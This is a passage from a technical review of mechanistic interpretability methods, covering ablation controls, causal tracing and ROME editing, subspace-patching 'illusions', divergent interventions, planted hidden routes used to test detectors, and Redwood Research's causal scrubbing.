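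### A disturbance of the same size

In Yavuz's first experiment, zeroing random neurons did no harm, so that control did not reveal that the chosen neurons were nearly constant. A different control, applied at the same place in the network, can test whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) built such a control for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

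Mean ablation is equivalent to adding the block's average output minus its actual output to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia instead added this vector with its coordinates shuffled, or with the signs of about half of them flipped. The scrambled vector has the same size and is added at the same place, but it is no longer related to what the block computed. If mean ablation does no more damage than adding the scrambled vector, the damage is poor evidence that the block's content mattered.

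MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba blocks that process an image as a sequence, was tested on 50,000 images. In the smallest version, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and scrambled disturbances lowered it by almost exactly the same amount, with an average difference of −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to 0.016). The test can detect the effect of a disturbance's content when it matters more. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two classifiers without Mamba blocks, some real ablations lowered accuracy more than their scrambled versions did, by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points respectively.

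MambaVision's difference is small partly because removing any single component does little damage. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical difference by the typical damage. This ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so by this measure MambaVision resembles Swin-T.

Shuffling a vector's values can itself do damage. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation, perhaps because it moved large values into coordinates that are normally small. Flipping signs avoids moving values, but it is a weaker comparison because it leaves about half of them unchanged.

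The blocks' content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed several at once. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Scrambled disturbances in the same six places lowered it by 7.8 points, even when they kept the alignment between the blocks' vectors. A researcher who tested only single blocks would have concluded that their content hardly mattered.

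### Choices beyond the replacement

What to use as the replacement is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list for testing a circuit. The others are how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which token positions to include, whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

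These choices moved the score of the name-prediction circuit well away from the original 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, to well over 100% when Miller and colleagues used the circuit's own token positions. That last test best matches the original hypothesis, so a score so far above 100% casts some doubt on the hypothesis.

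The circuit's score also depends on whether logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. In the real data, scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matches the model on average partly because prompts where its logit difference is higher than the model's offset prompts where it is lower.

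The inputs used to find a circuit affect which connections it contains. In their study of copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits found with tokens of similar frequency overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits found with tokens of different frequencies by 36.6%. Changing the token frequency therefore made little more difference than drawing a new sample.

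Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether connections found at only one frequency helped most at that frequency. Under resampling, these connections had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy at their own frequency. Under zero ablation the advantage was at most 1.2 points, and they attribute the original advantage to resampling. However, zero ablation had reduced accuracy almost to chance in the three largest models, which left little room for any advantage. Mean ablation gave larger advantages in those models, of about 5 to 7 points, but these were not statistically significant. It remains unclear whether the small advantage is real.

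Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of how a model works. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale varied seven choices together, including the search method, the replacement, the source of corrupted prompts and the performance metric. Every option came from published software, and all the analyses used GPT-2 small and the name-prediction task.

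Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule classified each circuit by which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different classifications 73.2% of the time. The most common classification was a widespread circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the analyses), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

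| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Replacement | 70.1% |
| Performance metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a replacement would therefore do little by itself to resolve these analysts' disagreement. But much of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. With size fixed, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

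Other features of the study may exaggerate the instability. Mahale discarded the combinations that gave no circuit under a preset rule, so one metric accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of a quarter. The smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples, so many of the conflicting statements are about circuits that do the task badly. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single analysis, but the 73.2% figure may not apply to other models, tasks or sets of options.

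### Stating what the inference assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability papers to follow a norm from economics, where researchers who claim a cause also state the assumptions that would let their data establish it. They call these identification assumptions. A paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish the claim;
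3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

One such assumption would be that setting Yavuz's first 12 neurons to zero removes only information about the question. That assumption fails when tested with resampling. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching in general, none of which a large patching effect confirms: that the chosen components cover every causal route, that the patch doesn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question.

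Their audit of ten well-known papers found no section devoted to such assumptions. Six papers discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Eight wholly or partly substituted a score, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, for an argument that the experiment identified the cause. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section and counted this substitution in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

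The audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their failure to find a section that would appear in the main text is little evidence that it was missing. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu accept that they cannot estimate how common the problem is, and base their argument on the logic of causal claims.

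They also answer some likely objections. Researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the requirements by not making causal claims. Others may think formal rules are premature, but they reply that researchers already make these assumptions and only need to state them. They concede that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check for real tests.

Their example of a paper that needed the rule is "Interpretability in the Wild", which describes GPT-2's name-prediction circuit. They criticise it for leaving its assumptions unstated. That is a little unfair, because "Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it was not. The proposed section would have put that failure beside the causal claim, so readers could weigh them together.

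## Patching facts and names: changing an answer by a route the model does not use

Activation patching is evidence about a model's normal computation only if the patch doesn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use. This condition may not hold in work on how language models recall facts and names, where researchers have changed a model's answer by patching or editing places that other evidence suggests contribute little to it.

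### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where GPT-2 XL keeps facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store all its activations. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise is about three times the normal spread of such vectors, so the model usually loses the answer.
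3. Repeat the noisy run with one state, at one token and one layer, set back to its clean value. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's effect.

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer shows which states restore the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the answer has to pass through them.

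Like any denoising test, this shows that a clean state is sufficient to partly restore the answer, but not that the model needs that state. If either of two routes can carry "Seattle", both score highly on the map, yet the model can lose either one and still answer "Seattle".

A restored state also contains whatever earlier layers have already computed, so a high score at layer 15 does not mean that layer 15 looked up the fact. Meng and colleagues addressed this by restoring a state while holding the later MLPs at that token to their noisy values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention to its noisy values made no such difference, so early states depend on the middle MLPs to recover the answer. This result is better evidence for the role of those MLPs than the map is, but it comes from noisy runs and does not show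 whether a normal run needs them.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts when the model processes the last token of the subject. They tested this by rewriting facts in the weights, using a method they call Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the MLP's output matrix W as a lookup table, in which a vector k stands for the subject and Wk is what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix. Leaving out a correction for how often different inputs occur, the new matrix is

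W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

This gives W′k = v and leaves the output unchanged for any input perpendicular to k. On a standard set of test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, as they should if the model stores the fact there. They traced 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knows, edited each one at nine layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

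| Used to predict an edit's success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME is a hard test for tracing because its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Scores at the other layers varied so little that no measure could have predicted much, and the 94.7% is probably due largely to the drop at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It did best when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which is the goal most like tracing.

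Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing is a way to find where a run carries information about a fact, and editing is a way to find where a change to the weights best changes the answer. An edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. This seems right, but it also means that a successful edit does not confirm the location found by tracing. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can store the fact, which is a much weaker result than showing that the layer already stored it.

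*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had chosen 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a language model, because their activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to those heads made the model more truthful, and adding one to 16 random heads worked much worse. But the vector was computed from the same activity statistics used to choose the heads, which put the random heads at a disadvantage. When the experimenters instead optimized the edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Editing a single head was enough for five of 24 heads picked at random. A comparison with random components can therefore mislead if the intervention suits only the chosen ones.

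Later work on facts mostly agrees with Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that tested more models and again found that the choice of layer predicted editing success better than tracing did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, reports that the relationship between tracing and editing also varies between models. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success rose and fell together across layers (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had faded. Disabling the MLPs agreed closely with tracing in both models (0.95 and 0.98), so in Dream the removal and restoration tests agreed with each other but not with editing. These comparisons are between layers,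 which is easier than predicting the outcome for each fact, where tracing failed in GPT-J.

The location can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 for a prompt ending "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a layer found with one prompt may not be where the model keeps the fact in general.

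### A direction that controls the answer without carrying it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a patch can work in a place the model doesn't use, starting with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units, and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but does not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second unit, h₂, dormant because it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third unit, h₃, carries the answer.

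An experimenter can also patch a direction that mixes several units. Let v be a direction of length 1, and h′ the hidden units on another input, x′. The patch replaces the amount of v in h with the amount of v in h′, and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. The amount of v in h is x/√2, so

patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

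output = (x′ − x) + x = x′

The patch changes the answer to x′ even though h₃ still holds x. It takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁, which no later component uses, and writes half of that difference into h₂, which affects the output.

Removing the direction v is just as effective. Subtracting the component of h along v leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0. In the table, x = 1 and the inputs average 3.

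| New value for the direction | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Its value when the input is 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Its average value | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Zero | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

Replacing h₃ with its value on 5, its average or zero again gives outputs of 5, 3 and 0, respectively. A better choice of replacement helped with the component that always outputs 5, but it doesn't help here, because even the least harmful constant makes the network return the same number for every input. By all these tests, the direction seems to control the answer and to be necessary for it.

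The argument from ablation fails here at its first premise, that replacing something the computation doesn't depend on would leave performance unchanged. Besides deleting information, removing v moves h₂ from 0 to −x/2, a value h₂ never normally takes unless x is 0, and this cancels the answer that h₃ still carries.

The claim that the network "never uses" v assumes that the three units are its real parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes reverses the roles. We can also describe the hidden activity with v and two directions perpendicular to it, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, −1)/√3. The first of these two varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0. In this description v carries the answer, and h₃ is the mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The network's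 outputs give no reason to prefer either description. We have more reason to keep the built-in parts of a transformer separate, because heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activity with the residual stream that bypasses it.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small's name-prediction circuit. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and the name movers in later layers use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it changes the answer as intended, to find one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts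 that differed only in the order of the first two names. A fall of 100% in the logit difference means that the right name no longer has a higher logit than the other name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% (a rise) | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
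| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on what it writes. Those dimensions correspond to h₁. When the researchers removed them from the MLP direction, it lost most of its effect. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the residual-stream direction the researchers instead removed the part that the name movers cannot read. That direction kept most of its effect.

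Patching one direction in the MLP also had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. The toy network behaves the same way if h₃ stands for the route around the MLP. Patching all of h₁ and h₂ leaves h₂ at 0 and the output at x, while patching only a mixture of the two changes the output to x′.

Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, places and sentence templates, so the MLP direction was not just fitted to particular examples. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with an even larger effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned about names.

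"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that is disconnected from the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP hardly changed the answer.

The same mathematics applies to ROME. A ROME edit adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, scaled by how far the input points in a chosen direction, and an intervention on a single direction can have nearly the same effect. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits this way in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Without the disconnected part, the imitations achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore create its own route through a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why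 ROME worked in so many layers for Hase and colleagues. This isn't a flaw in ROME as a way to change a model, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, agree that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They consider the directions facts about how a network represents information, and see no reason why a direction the network uses should avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore.

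To show this, they test h₃ in the toy network by removing the disconnected part of its direction. That direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into the disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part leaves 20% of the effect, so changing the input from 1 to 5 moves the output to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, h₃ counts as illusory even though it is the one unit that carries the answer.

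That 20% depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues keep the second part at its shortened length. The definition of patching used above requires a direction of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the whole effect. But the test then accepts the supposedly illusory direction as well:

| Direction | Effect left at shortened length | Effect left at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
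| (0, 0, 1), which is h₃ | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 40% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in the toy network. That network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and every direction reduces to that one once its disconnected part is removed. In an MLP with 768 outputs, many directions can remain distinct after this removal, so the test does not necessarily fail in GPT-2.

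They also think the effect in GPT-2 is too weak to matter. The MLP direction changed 4.2% of answers, whereas in their own study of Alpaca, DAS directions gave the intended answer about 85% of the time. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. This is true when the logit difference starts near zero, but GPT-2's averages about 3.5 on these prompts, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The direction therefore has a substantial effect, though rarely enough to change the answer without help from other components.

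Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiments is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may do nothing but produce one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation even if it had no disconnected part. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new prompts for testing.

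The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their directions changed about 70% of answers when patched in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret a direction that works only through activity that is normally absent. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP contains two strong signals about the names that normally cancel, because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and so many exact cancellations would be surprising. Their success with random weights also supports this view, since training could not have produced the signals there.

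### Harmless and harmful divergence

Patching the toy network puts its hidden units in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call this divergence and show that it is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activity of two neurons fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

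They also tested three common kinds of intervention on real networks, including DAS, and found divergence in all of them. Divergence alone is therefore no reason to reject an experiment. A divergence d is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, as when Wd = 0 and so W(h + d) = Wh. It is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden route, or if it changes the network's behaviour in ways the experimenter's tests don't cover. In the toy example with inputs 1 and 5, moving h₁ from 1 to 3 is harmless, but moving h₂ from 0 to 2 is harmful.

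Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a model's answers may not care which route a patch takes, but anyone claiming that the model normally uses the patched direction has to rule out a hidden route. Grant and colleagues partly address the problem by adding a training term that keeps patched activity closer to natural activity. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. However, it reduces divergence in general, and a small divergence can still be harmful.

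### Planting hidden routes to test detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work through a hidden route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden routes to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

ReLU(u·z − b)

where z is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and b is higher than u·z ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit outputs 0 on all those prompts, so the model's behaviour doesn't change, but a patch that pushes z far enough along u will activate it.

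The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions. They counted a successful intervention as working through the wrong mechanism if switching off the planted units changed the answer back.

Liu and Chen propose a test for these cases that uses neurons downstream of the patch, whereas the obvious test measures how far the patched activity is from natural activity at the patch itself. They rerun the patched model while restricting each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much the logit difference falls. The score is this fall divided by a typical natural logit difference. If the restriction reduces the patched difference from 4 to 1 and a typical natural difference is 3, the score is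 (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

The next table shows the chance that each detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5. Some planted routes push single neurons outside their normal range. Others spread the signal over 128 neurons and keep each within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

| Detector | Single neurons out of range | Only the combination unusual |
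|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activity | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activity towards similar natural runs | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance is often a worse detector than guessing, because patches that work for the wrong reason tend to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can change the answer through a planted route, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger one. The restriction test does well on the easier routes, partly because it nearly switches off the planted units, and Liu and Chen defined the cases by switching those units off. No detector is reliable on the harder routes, and none clearly beat guessing on "he" or "she" in the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B.

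DAS tends to find hidden routes when they exist. When Liu and Chen trained it with the easier planted routes available, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task drew most of their effect from those routes. On "is" or "are", where the natural signal is stronger, the share was 7% or less in GPT-2 small and 17–76% in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped much less when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions the model uses. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still used the planted routes.

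In models that nobody has altered, at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary patching and ordinary DAS in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, with a possible exception in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded the main natural directions from the search, about 30% of DAS's successes on "is" or "are" (49 of 154 in one version) depended heavily on such neurons. They present these as candidates for changing the answer by a route the model does not use, because there is no planted route to check them against.

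The low rates are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted routes, the same test detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes on the easier routes but at most 2.6% on the harder ones. An unaltered model could therefore contain many routes of the harder kind without the test detecting them.

### Necessary on average and necessary for one input

Causal tracing, DAS and most ablation studies report averages over many prompts. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about a single input, and they use Judea Pearl's three-level scheme to explain why these averages cannot establish it. The lowest level concerns whether two things vary together, and the middle level concerns the average effect of changing one of them. The highest level concerns a single case, such as whether this output would have been different if that component had been different. They place patching experiments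 on the middle level and claims of necessity on the highest.

Average and individual effects can differ greatly. In an invented example, ten prompts each have a logit difference of 4 in favour of the right answer, and an experimenter ablates three components in turn.

| Component | Change in the logit difference | Average fall | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Falls by 2 on every prompt | 2 | 0 of 10 |
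| B | Falls by 10 on two prompts, no change on eight | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| C | Falls by 5 on five prompts, rises by 5 on five | 0 | 5 of 10 |

A and B have the same average effect, but only B is necessary for any of the right answers. C has no average effect but is necessary for half of them.

Evidence at the highest level need not be exceptionally difficult to get for a trained network, although Joshi and colleagues regard it as such. An experimenter can choose the replacement and rerun exactly the same input. If the model picks its words at random, the experimenter also has to reuse the same random numbers. Researchers usually already have the results for individual prompts because they need them to calculate the average.

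Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer counts as a counterfactual test. It always does when the claim is about one input and a fully specified replacement. The researcher must specify whether later components can respond to the change or must keep their original values. For resample ablation, the researcher must also specify the other input, because whether a component is necessary can depend on which prompt its replacement comes from. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had judged the request harmful, a researcher must first know which change in the model's activity amounts to that judgement.

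However, exact reruns don't solve the problem of dormant routes. In the toy network, setting the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 to zero changes the output to 0 for every nonzero input. The direction is therefore necessary for each of those inputs separately, relative to that replacement, without any averaging. But h₃ carries the answer both before and after the ablation, and the output changes only because the ablation activates h₂.

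## Testing a whole hypothesis instead of one component

The claim that a component is necessary predicts only that replacing it will hurt performance. A hypothesis about the whole mechanism predicts much more, including which replacements will not hurt performance and which wrong answers the others will produce. Several groups have designed tests of these extra predictions.

### A network that checks parentheses

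Redwood Research tested its method, causal scrubbing, on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each and classifies 99.99% of random strings correctly. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of "(" and ")" and every ")" closes an earlier "(". For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, because its second ")" has no earlier "(" left to close.

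One way to check for unopened pairs is to keep a running count of the nesting depth and make sure it never goes below zero. This network seems to count from right to left, so ")" raises the depth and "(" lowers it.

The main claim was that three heads supply the information that decides the answer. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with "(", while head 2.1 checks that the depth never goes negative. Two further claims describe where these heads get their information:

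- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only the vector at the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has recorded what share of the string is "(".
- Head 2.1 uses a separate signal from every position, which indicates whether the depth is negative there.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

The test has six steps.

1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as "the depth never goes negative", and arrows show which quantities the network computes from which.
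2. Match each node to a part of the network. Under the hypothesis, parts without a match don't matter.
3. Draw a reference string and note its correct label.
4. Working back from the output, draw a new string for each matched part that agrees with the reference string on that part's node. Replace the part's activity with its activity on the new string. For unmatched parts, use a string drawn at random.
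5. If the hypothesis also describes how a part gets its value, repeat step 4 for that part's own inputs.
6. Compute the loss against the reference label, and average over many reference strings.

Suppose the reference string is "(())". Head 1.0 may take its activity from "())(", which also has equal numbers of "(" and ")" and starts with "(". Head 2.1 may take its activity from "())", whose depth, counted from the right, is 1, 2, 1. Neither string is balanced, but if the main claim is right, the network should still answer "balanced". A single run that tests all three claims can combine activity from 51 strings.

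The score is 100% if the loss stays at its normal 0.0003, and 0% if it rises to 4.30, the loss when the correct labels are shuffled.

| What the hypothesis specified | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| Also where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| Also where head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

### What a fall in performance shows

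If the hypothesis were correct and complete, none of these swaps would change the network's performance, so a fall in performance shows that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. An ordinary ablation relies on the doubtful premise that replacing an unused component does no harm. Here, the premise that the swaps do no harm follows from the hypothesis, which specifies which activations are interchangeable. If an unusual mixture of strings lowers performance, the network depends on something the hypothesis left out.

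If the swaps don't reduce performance, that supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a false hypothesis could pass the same test. The support is stronger when the hypothesis allows more swaps. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows none, so it always scores 100% without explaining anything.

A more detailed hypothesis is expected to score lower, because each added claim exposes it to more swaps. Redwood Research concludes that the account is subtly wrong in several ways, either because it misses some routes or because it describes the features imprecisely. The fall from 93% to 72% does not mean that the simpler account is truer, since the simpler account makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

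The percentages are also hard to interpret. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a network that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. It would score 87%, which is higher than the scores of two of the four hypotheses. One reason those two score lower is that the scrubbed network is still very confident when it is wrong, and confident errors greatly increase cross-entropy loss. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost all useful information.

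Scrubbing also tests the claim about head 2.1 unusually harshly, because the head reacts to a problem at any position and scrubbing draws a separate string for each position. If each string had a 2% chance of carrying a stray sign of imbalance, a mixture of 40 strings would have a 55% chance of containing at least one such sign.

A few months later, a member of the team commented on the Redwood Research post that he had thought he knew how to interpret these numbers but was now "pretty confused" about them. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

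The method is more clearly useful for comparing hypotheses. Redwood's researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by looking for what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer language model, a simple version of that account recovered only 35% of performance. A revised version, which let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some further routes, recovered 86%.

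### False hypotheses that pass

Scrubbing can't separate two features that always agree in the data, and it separates them poorly if they usually agree. One hypothesis left out the check for an initial "(" and claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the numbers, yet it still recovered 88%. The error became apparent only when a better description reached 93%.

A hypothesis can also score too well if it omits a component that makes the correct answer less likely, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Such a component may be useful in general but harmful on the test prompts. Replacing its activity with activity from random inputs then improves performance, which can hide the damage caused by errors elsewhere in the hypothesis.

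Even the way researchers divide up the network can raise the score. An early version of the claim about head 2.1 recovered 77%. When they split the signal at each position into several terms and drew each term from a different string, the score rose to 84%, although this allowed more swaps. Mixing the terms had diluted stray signs of imbalance, and the researchers rejected the improvement as unjustified. (The 84% in the table comes from a different change, a definition of depth that fits the network's attention better.)

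Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. Here the adversary could require all the terms at a position to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also allows, and the score would drop back to 77%.

Another limitation is that scrubbing tests only swaps that should do no harm. The researchers said they left out swaps that should do harm because these could put the network into unfamiliar states, so a correct hypothesis might fail. To find out whether head 0.0 mattered at all, they had to add a more ordinary ablation. They replaced the head's activity with activity from a random string, which lowered the score from 88% to 84%.

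Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, later wrote that the method had mainly contributed negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of networks larger than toy models. Another researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on tiny networks, and that the modular-addition hypothesis of Nanda and colleagues had held up well under a test of this kind.

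### Predicting the new answer

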